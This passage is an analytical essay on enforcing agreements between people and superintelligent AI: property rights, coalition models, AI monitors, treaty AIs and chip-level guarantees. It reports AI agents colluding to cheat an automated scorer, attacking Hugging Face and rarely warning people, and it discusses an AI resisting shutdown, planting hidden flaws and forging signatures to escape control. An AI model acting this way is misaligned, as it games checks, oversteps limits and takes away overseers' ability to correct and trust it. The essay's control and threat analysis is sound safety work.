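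Assadi concludes that AI systems should own property. An AI with savings and trading partners has something to lose in a revolution, unlike one with no legal standing. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could earn money and buy them, and it might find that safer than revolt. Unlike Thompson's argument about rival AIs, this one doesn't depend on people producing anything an AI wants, because robbing people who lived entirely off their investments would still make every other owner nervous.

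Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to own property, but for a different reason. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to switch off or retrain an AI with the wrong goals. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act faster. In their model, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

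They would instead let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might give an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more gives both sides something to lose by fighting. Keeping the peace then becomes each side's best choice if it expects the other to do the same.

This depends on trade with people rather than on AI systems policing one another. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would fail for an AI that could defeat people with almost no effort or loss and had nothing to gain from trading with them. It could also fail if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, so they oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce.

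Property also gives a court something to take away. A penalty is little threat to an AI that already expects people to switch it off, but a court can fine an AI with an income, and can set the fine at any size. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because the immediate harm may be zero. Suppose a secret self-upgrade is worth 100 to an AI, and regulators catch a quarter of such upgrades. If the AI keeps the upgrade even when caught, the fine must be above 400 to deter it. An AI that owned only 300 would still gain, on average, by taking the risk.

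### Would AI systems leave people out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer the argument from shared law in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't alarm his neighbours, because they don't expect him to steal from people too. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while ignoring people's. All the AIs would gain from this, since otherwise they would have to treat most of the Earth as the property of creatures that seem hardly able to move or think.

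If an AI robbed humans, other AIs might fear being next, partly because they wouldn't know what it would do afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be able to inspect one another's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. An AI that could check directly whether another meant to rob it would learn little from how that AI treated people.

They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions. We can safely predict that humans would soon hold the power, though nobody can say exactly when or how the arrangement would end. They think a world where people own most things and superintelligent AIs obey them would be just as unstable.

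Assadi considers whether AI systems might protect property only for AIs, or only for those with superhuman skill at acting together, instead of respecting everyone's property. He thinks a gradual transition makes such lines hard to draw. Today's AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he expects a long period in which people and AIs work in the same organisations. Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his cart. Assadi also doubts that AIs could read one another's minds well enough to remove every doubt, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

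He concedes that the argument would fail if a single AI quickly outgrew all the others, since it would have no peers to alarm. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

One of Assadi's historical examples supports the other side. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and moved them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi points out that this made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made later wars worse. But white Americans kept buying and improving land. They could see that they weren't in the group losing its property, so the seizure gave them little reason to doubt their own titles. The line between people and AI might be at least as clear, unless the two had become too mixed to tell apart.

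*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks what keeps a powerful majority committed to a law that protects the weak. If any group of agents would have the same reasons to keep such a law, people may be safe. If the commitment comes from human traits, such as empathy or a preference for conformity, AI systems might not share it.

### When does the fear of being next protect the weak?

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formalized this fear in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They model governments in which no court or constitution protects members from one another. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and allies add theirs together. In the simplest version, any subgroup with more than half the total power can expel everyone else without loss. The survivors can't make binding promises to spare one another afterwards, so before joining an expulsion, each party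 considers what would happen to it next.

A single party counts as stable. A larger group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of its power. If it contains one or more such groups, the one with the least total power takes over. Its members prefer it because they divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each gets a bigger share when the others are weaker.

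Two unequal parties are never stable together, because the stronger one has more than half the power and can expel the other. Three parties with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are stable. None of them has more than half the total power of 12, so none can expel the others alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

Suppose these three are AI systems and people are a fourth party.

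| People's power | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | The three AIs expel people |
| 1.5 | People and the two weaker AIs expel the strongest AI |
| 6 | The three AIs expel people |
| 13 | People expel all three AIs |

If people have a power of 1.5, they are useful allies. Together with the two weaker AIs they have 8.5, and the AI with 4 has less than half of that, so the three can safely stay together after expelling the AI with 5. If people have only 0.9, the total is 7.9. The AI with 4 would then have a majority and could expel its partners, so the AI with 3 will not join. The three AIs remain stable without people, and none of them has reason to fear being expelled next. The dividing line is a power of exactly 1.

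Extra power doesn't always help. If people had a power of 6, they would be the strongest party but would still have less than half the total, and the three AIs would be better off uniting against them.

People facing superintelligent AIs would probably have far less than 1 on this scale, but even a very weak party can survive if its power decides who has a majority. Suppose the AIs have powers of 5, 3 and 1.95. Without people, the strongest AI has more power than the other two combined and could expel both. People with a power of only 0.1 would raise the opposition to 5.05, and no stable majority could form inside the group of four. The two weaker AIs would protect people to protect themselves. But if the strongest AI's power grew by a little more than 1%, it would have a majority and could expel everyone else.

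The model therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply in most cases where people are very weak. It leaves out the economic damage that Assadi emphasises, since an expulsion in the model destroys nothing. If people own 5% of everything, AIs would be better off leaving them alone than losing more than 5% of the total through fear and disrupted trade. That loss may be realistic if people and AIs share thousands of companies and contracts, but AIs that could verify one another's intentions might lose almost nothing.

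### AI systems as monitors

A shared law also needs someone to notice when an AI breaks it. If the monitors come from the AI population itself, Mohseni's tipping point, the share of misaligned AIs above which they take over, is

*z* = 1 − *x* / (*σq*).

Here *x* is the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to people, *σ* is the fraction of a violator's resources that monitors remove, and *q* is the chance of detecting a violator when every monitor is honest.

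Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources for people and monitors remove 80% of what a violator has. If honest monitors detect half of all violators, misaligned AIs die out as long as they make up less than 75% of the population. If honest monitors detect only 15%, misaligned AIs die out only if they make up less than 17%. If one AI in five were misaligned, misaligned AIs would die out in the first case but spread in the second. Below 12.5% detection, they would spread however rare they were at the start.

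Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AI systems become more capable. An agreement that left people less would be easier to police, because an AI would gain less by breaking it. If aligned AIs left people only 5%, the tipping point at 15% detection would rise from 17% to 58%.

Generosity is hard to sustain even among AIs that all care about people to some degree. In another of Mohseni's results, each AI that cares benefits when a different AI provides for people, so the less caring ones leave the giving to the most caring. The givers keep fewer resources and so grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares less than a lone AI would have to in order to keep people above their pre-AI standard of living, people eventually fall to that standard or below it. So a single well-aligned AI is not enough to protect them. A tax on every AI would stop the free-riding, but the AIs would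 have to enforce it on one another.

### What 1,200 agents did

Recent evidence about how AI systems treat one another's misconduct is discouraging. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Of those 1,200 agents, 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

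The agents had begun by sharing ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR's inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents ended their own runs to collect information for the others. The agents put much effort into deceiving the scorer but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

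Very few agents objected. According to the explanatory website *The Hugging Face Incident*, agents in at least 20 transcripts asked themselves whether they should join the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quote one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and mention another that vetoed a plan to manipulate people, although it had helped to start the attack. The roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack can't all count as objectors, since they were using the same board to cheat.

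Assadi could fairly answer that these agents had no property, legal rights or future income to lose. Nearly all the activity also came from one unreleased model, so the incident is better evidence about copies of one system than about rivals with different goals. It supports Salib and Goldstein's worry about copies that coordinate easily. The task may also have made cheating unusually likely. The agents had instructions to hack, and according to the comments, METR estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way.

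The investigators themselves ran into the problem of AI monitors. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. The comments quote a footnote in METR's report about an agent that submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The first AI to analyse the transcript did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that either AI had played down the deception on purpose. But a monitor that judges misconduct more leniently than people do will miss violations even if it is honest.

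The inquiry covered only a week of activity, so it doesn't show how these agents behaved at other times, and OpenAI limited the questions it could address. Still, its findings give little reason to hope that AI systems will report one another without being designed to.

### Building a treaty AI

The parties would design a treaty AI to enforce their agreement and give it enough power to do so, rather than rely on the AI systems that happen to exist.

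People have set up enforcers over themselves before. The American states gave their military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union accepted courts that can rule against them. But rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with the weapons it would need to restrain them. A country that disarmed would have to rely on officials whose loyalties might change, and on the governments that appointed them.

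An AI might be easier to trust because its builders could fix its rules in advance and test how it applied them. The parties would agree on the text of the treaty, train a system to follow it and inspect the result. They would then give it control of weapons, data centres or whatever else it needed, and dismantle the forces that could resist it. It could examine each side's secrets and report only whether that side had complied, whereas any human inspector would come away knowing the secrets. If the parties wanted incompatible things, it could hold the lottery that Powell described and make the loser accept the result.

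Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that such an institution could pursue the same aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. An AI's goals are digital information, so its builders could store many exact copies in different places, correct errors as they arose, and compare later versions with the original.

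The parties would then not have to worry about new leaders breaking their predecessors' promises. They would still face the regress of enforcers, because someone would have to hold the treaty AI to its own promises, and they would have to solve that problem by designing the AI correctly.

### Handing over power

Two parties of similar strength could hand over their power to a treaty AI in steps. Suppose each starts with 10 units of power and gives the treaty AI 2 per round. After two rounds, the treaty AI has 8 and each party has 6, so it outranks either one. After three rounds, it has 12 and they have 8 between them, so it outranks both together. Each side runs some risk during the transfer, but neither has to disarm while the other keeps everything.

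The transfer is very different if an AI has a power of 100 and people have 2. Even if people give the treaty AI all their power, it will be weaker than the original AI until the original AI has given up more than 49. Almost all of the enforcer's strength would have to come from the AI it was supposed to restrain. The original AI could also stop at 40, when it would still be stronger, and keep whatever people had conceded.

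A stronger party might still agree to a treaty if it would lose enough by fighting. But an AI that could take everything with almost no losses would gain very little from the treaty, and it might get what it wanted by waiting until it was stronger.

### Hidden flaws

*The case for AI property rights* calls a treaty AI a "treaty bot" and raises two objections. One party might secretly build in a flaw to exploit later, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to design the system or inspect it properly.

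People would be the less sophisticated party. Suppose their inspectors have a 90% chance of finding any flaw an AI plants in the software. If people break off the talks whenever they find one, the AI's best plan is to plant a single flaw, which has a 10% chance of going unnoticed. But complicated software is full of honest mistakes, so a flaw may not prove bad faith. If people repair whatever they find and continue, the AI can plant ten flaws, and the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

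If Anyone Builds It treats the difference in skill between AIs and people as central. Two superintelligent AIs might jointly oversee the building of a third, because each could check the other's work. People could watch the same process without being able to propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from a trap. The treaty AI could therefore enforce agreements between AIs well but enforce those between AIs and people poorly.

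People could ask other AI systems to inspect the design. This would help most if the inspectors had different goals and a flaw would benefit only one of them, since the rest would have a reason to expose it. They would have much less reason to expose a flaw that let all of them take what people had. The agents' sharing of ways to cheat in July 2026 is a reason not to use copies of the same model as inspectors.

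A simpler treaty AI would be easier to inspect, but it might not keep up with the AI it was restraining. The parties could allow upgrades, but people would then have to vet each new version, probably understanding each one less than the last.

The inspection need not be perfect, as long as people prefer the treaty, with its risk of a hidden flaw, to what they would get without it. In the earlier four-period example, people could expect an average of 0.56 a period from fighting at once. An enforced agreement that split the gains from peace equally would give them 0.66. If a flawed treaty AI would leave them with nothing, the agreement is worth signing only when the chance of a flaw is below about 15%.

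One period later, people could expect only 0.08 from fighting, compared with 0.18 from a treaty that split the gains from peace equally. They would do better to sign even if the chance of a flaw were as high as 55%. People therefore have more reason to accept a treaty AI they cannot check as they become weaker.

### Terms that never expire

In that example, a treaty signed in the first period would give people 66% of everything, while one signed a period later would give them 18%. If a treaty AI enforced the terms for millions of years, that short delay would reduce people's share for the rest of history. But the technology for a treaty AI may not be ready until AI systems have become far stronger.

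The terms would also reflect who held power at the signing. If the leaders of the great powers had AI systems loyal to them personally, rather than to their countries, they could divide the world among themselves and have the treaty AI protect the division. They wouldn't need soldiers or taxpayers afterwards, so nobody else could make them reconsider. Everyone left out would have been safer with an enforcer that was easier to overthrow.

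This could happen gradually rather than through one grand bargain. Governments might first let a jointly built AI monitor a few weapons, then settle disputes over them, and then give it control of more. Each step could be sensible, since every party saves money when it no longer has to prepare for war. But each would also leave fewer independent forces that could correct a mistake.

An expiry date would limit the damage, but it would bring back the commitment problem. Suppose the treaty AI had to return everyone's weapons after 50 years. As the date approached, each side would prepare for the period after it, and the side that expected to be stronger would have no reason to renew the old terms.

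The parties could instead let the treaty AI keep the weapons permanently and leave most other questions open. This arrangement might prevent conquest while people and AI systems kept changing their laws, cultures and trading arrangements. They would still need a way to amend the treaty if it contained a mistake. Requiring both sides to agree to amendments would protect people only if the treaty AI could tell real consent from consent that a cleverer party had obtained by threats or manipulation.

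## Could limits built into computer chips be the enforcer?

A computer chip has no interests of its own, and nobody can bribe it or convince it that the other side has agreed to an amendment. If chips stopped working whenever their user broke an agreement, they would avoid much of what makes states and treaty AIs unreliable as enforcers. Chips that could not run a forbidden program would also remove the gain from breaking the agreement, so they would not need to win a fight or make threats. Under the deterrence condition, other guarantors must threaten more harm than a breach is worth.

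A hardware-enabled guarantee is a device built into a chip or its casing that limits what the chip can do or reports what it has done, and that the user cannot easily remove. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest using such devices where deterrence fails, for instance against terrorists who don't mind punishment or states strong enough to resist it. Deterrence might fail against a superintelligent AI for both reasons.

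### A limit that intelligence cannot break

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for this kind of enforcer in *Provably safe systems* on the grounds that an AI, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible". For example, no amount of intelligence will find two even numbers with an odd sum. If engineers could prove that a chip can't run a forbidden program, the proof would hold against an AI of any strength, so people could restrain a superintelligence without being stronger than it.

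Under their plan, powerful chips would run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they obey certain rules. People would write the rules, with help from AI. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but not the checker that verifies the proof. Checking a proof is quick and simple, even when finding it takes an enormous search. One checker is only 300 lines of code. People would therefore not have to trust the AI that wrote the program, or even understand how it found the proof.

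Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of a safety rule exists, some sequence of steps must break the rule. A capable enough AI might find that sequence.

AI has since become much better at finding proofs. In 2022 the best system that Tegmark and Omohundro cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one large collection. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the checking program Lean verified its proofs.

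The hardware is much less advanced. Tegmark and Omohundro left others to develop a rigorous theory of provably compliant hardware and formal models of how a device detects tampering. David Dalrymple originally imagined a tamper-proof device with no software bugs that would enforce its rules without telling any authority where it was or what it was doing. In the 2025 report on flexible guarantees, Petrie, Dalrymple and their colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. They expect that the first devices will have to send some information to people, and that inspectors will have to visit them.

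### How a guaranteed chip would work

Suppose an agreement lets an AI run on 10,000 chips in one data centre but forbids it to train a more capable successor.

Each chip would contain a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. A 256-bit private key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer making 10³⁰ guesses a second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all, so even a superintelligence could not find the key by guessing.

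A second, smaller processor, which Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read everything that went in or out. It would produce signed receipts for the chip's work. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 5 units of computation to a new model, their receipts could be combined into a statement that the model took less than 12 units, without revealing anything else about the model. Inspectors would also want to know that the chips had done no secret work. If the data centre could perform 100 units a day and the receipts covered only 92, the operator would have to account for the other 8, perhaps with signed records that some chips were idle.

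The chips would also need a licence, a signed permission to run for a certain time or do a certain amount of computation. In *Chapter 8* of an online essay on how to prevent the creation of AI that could replace people, Aguirre (2025) proposes licences for small amounts of either, so that the holder needs new ones almost continuously. Withholding the next licence would switch the model off. This could work better than an off-switch, because an AI that cut communications to block an "off" signal would also cut itself off from its next licence, and would stop without anyone having to act.

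Aguirre also proposes giving each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so chips that could connect only in groups of 100 would be of little use for it. Another limit could cap how fast a model runs.

To stop the AI from copying itself elsewhere, the guarantee processor could encrypt the model before it left the casing, so that only approved chips could decrypt it. The casing would contain sensors to detect tampering. If someone opened it, a separate circuit would erase the private key and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

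The devices would need software updates to fix flaws and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months. The power to write the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states that had to agree on them.

The AI would need protection too, because people who could withhold its licence at any time could switch it off even if it kept its side of the agreement. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which could guarantee the AI some computing power. But the guarantee would offer little protection if people could cancel it in the next update. To prevent that, the device would have to restrict its own future updates, which Petrie and colleagues think is probably not feasible in early versions. Those versions would therefore restrict the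 AI more than they restricted people.

### What American law would require

Governments currently want much less from chips, mainly to know where they are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes an estimate that smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

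One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a trusted server and time its signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, whatever sent it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Of the methods CSET compared, which included satellite positioning and video inspections, only the timed signal and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signal did.

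The Chip Security Act would require checks of this sort. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government $12 million up to 2031. A trade group that includes the chip designer Nvidia called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip was in.

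The bill's requirements have become weaker. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would have been a form of enforcement. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted, and regular audits could be enough. It does not direct the government to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, and it would exempt chips inside the United States.

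In November, the Chip Security Act was still being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passed. Rehman also notes that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived. If the act passed in this form, it could help people find chips, but it would not let anyone switch off an AI.

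### What a proof leaves out

The timed signal shows how a limit can be unbreakable in theory and still fail. Physics guarantees that whatever signed the reply was within 1,500 kilometres of the server, but concluding that the chip signed it assumes that the private key never left the chip. If someone extracted the key and put it in another device near the server, the chip could be anywhere.

Any proof about hardware depends on assumptions like this. Engineers prove things about a description of the chip in which every signal is a 0 or a 1, but the actual chip also heats up, draws varying amounts of power and makes errors when its voltage drops. An attacker might work out a secret from its power use, or lower the voltage at the right moment to make a check fail, without contradicting the proof. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections of secure hardware. The argument from a computer's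 finite number of states has the same gap, because it covers only the states in the description.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more extreme version of this worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". A superintelligence probably wouldn't need new physics to defeat a chip, because it could exploit some ordinary effect that the designers hadn't accounted for.

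Even a chip that worked exactly as described could enforce only rules about computing. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches for weaknesses in software, perhaps to repair them or to exploit them. The computation may be the same in both cases, so the chip cannot distinguish them. It also cannot detect whether an AI has manipulated an election or bought up farmland. People could make renewal of the AI's licence depend on whether it kept its promises about such things, but somebody would have to judge whether it had, and an AI could deceive or bribe that person.

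Requiring several signatures would make this harder. If a licence needed five signatures out of seven, an AI would have to win over five people to get one it didn't deserve. But any three signers could break the agreement from the human side by refusing to renew a licence the AI did deserve. Requiring fewer signatures would protect the AI better but people less.

People can also make a secure lock useless. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

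### Who makes and updates the chips

People would have to trust the factories as well as the design. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking apart some of the finished chips to check that they match the design. If 1% of chips had a hidden flaw, inspectors who took apart 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed chip. But an AI might need only a few. If 16 chips in a batch of 100,000 were flawed, the same inspection would have about a 5% chance of finding one, and inspectors can't take apart every chip.

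The software has a similar weakness. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems writing the programs that verify complicated claims, while other AI systems spend at least as much computing power looking for faults. That might be the only way to finish in time, but the programs could contain the same kind of hidden flaws that made a treaty AI hard to trust. Proofs would help, because a simple checker could reject a program that broke the rules, whichever AI wrote it, but the checker would not detect a loophole in the rules themselves.

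Updates are also a risk, because anyone who could forge the right signatures could change the rules on every chip at once. But if the chips accepted no updates, people could never repair a flaw they found later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore combines checks on the chip with others that don't depend on it, including network taps, sensors that estimate how much computing is going on, repeating part of the work elsewhere, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. An AI would have to defeat several of these at once to hide a large breach. But more checks produce more records, and Daley warns that better AI can infer more secrets from them. If a superintelligence received records from human facilities to check that people were keeping their side of the bargain, it might learn a great deal about how to attack those facilities.

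### Chips outside the system

A guarantee built into one chip does not constrain an AI running on another, and chips sold before the guarantee existed would lack it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding devices to existing equipment or changing only its software, as well as designing new chips. Owners of old chips would still have to hand them over or accept the changes.

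Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the guarantee. After three years, the old chips would supply only an eighth of the total. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (the slow estimate that Peter Barnett cites), the old chips could by then do work that would take 27 times as many of them today, which would make them more dangerous despite their smaller share.

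Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices could govern only the AI that needs the most computing power, and that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the device. Their model gives some reason to think such a state would stay. It would gain nothing by cheating if it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, the expected value of cheating at those limits is 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.

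These numbers describe rival states. An AI might value winning at far more than 1.5 times its share of an agreement, and if it controlled a chip factory, it could leave the agreement in the same way. The device can restrain a superintelligence only while the AI has to run on chips that people supply. Such an AI might be unable to break out even if it were more intelligent than everyone who worked on the chips. People would have to control chip production for as long as they wanted the agreement to last.

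### Cracks in the cryptography

Guessing a private key would take longer than the universe has existed, but there may be a quicker way to find it. In the usual schemes, the public key contains enough information to work out the private one in principle. The schemes are secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do this. Nobody has proved that no fast way exists, so a forged signature is not "provably impossible" in the sense that Tegmark and Omohundro need.

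Cryptographers have broken schemes that once looked secure. One of them, SHA-1, condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the file itself. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues described a way to find two files with the same fingerprint much faster than by trial and error. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced such a pair, so a signature on one file would also be valid for the other.

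Newer cryptographic schemes can fail too. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, while the US standards agency, NIST, was still considering it as a standard. Their attack broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. These use different kinds of mathematics from SIKE, and NIST advises organisations to begin switching to them.

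A similar failure could ruin a hardware-enabled guarantee, because an AI that could forge signatures could issue its own licences, fake its receipts and send the chips new rules. Chips may stay in use for years, and if the circuit that checks signatures were permanent, people could not repair it with an update. Designers could use the newer standards from the start, or require two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics, so a forger would have to break both. But they might not learn of the next weakness in time. The researchers who broke SHA-1 and SIKE published their work, whereas a misaligned AI that found such a weakness on its own would have good reason to keep it secret.

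### Why the device should come early

Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still stop the shift to more capable, independent AI. As with a treaty AI, the terms would depend on how strong each side was when it signed.

A perfect device would enforce a good or bad deal for people equally well, and they could get a much worse deal by waiting to negotiate. Suppose that halting now would leave people with 40 and the AI with 10, while continuing would produce 200 for them to divide. Each side can refuse any deal that gives it less than it would get from halting. If each gets that minimum and they split the remaining 150 equally, people get 115 and the AI gets 85. If people wait until they can no longer halt anything, failed talks would leave them with 5 and the AI with 190. Splitting the remaining 5 equally would then give people 7.5 and the AI 192.5.

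The AI has a reason to want the early device too. If people expect to end up with 7.5, they do better by halting and keeping 40, which leaves the AI with 10. If the AI binds itself to the early terms, it gets 85.

But the technology may not be ready. Petrie and colleagues think secure casings and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop, and that early versions may have to be less secure. People could start with a cruder device and improve it, if the agreement let them keep installing updates and replacing chips as the AI became stronger. They would also have to make the AI believe they would halt it if it refused. An AI that doubted this could gain by drawing out the talks until they could no longer halt it.
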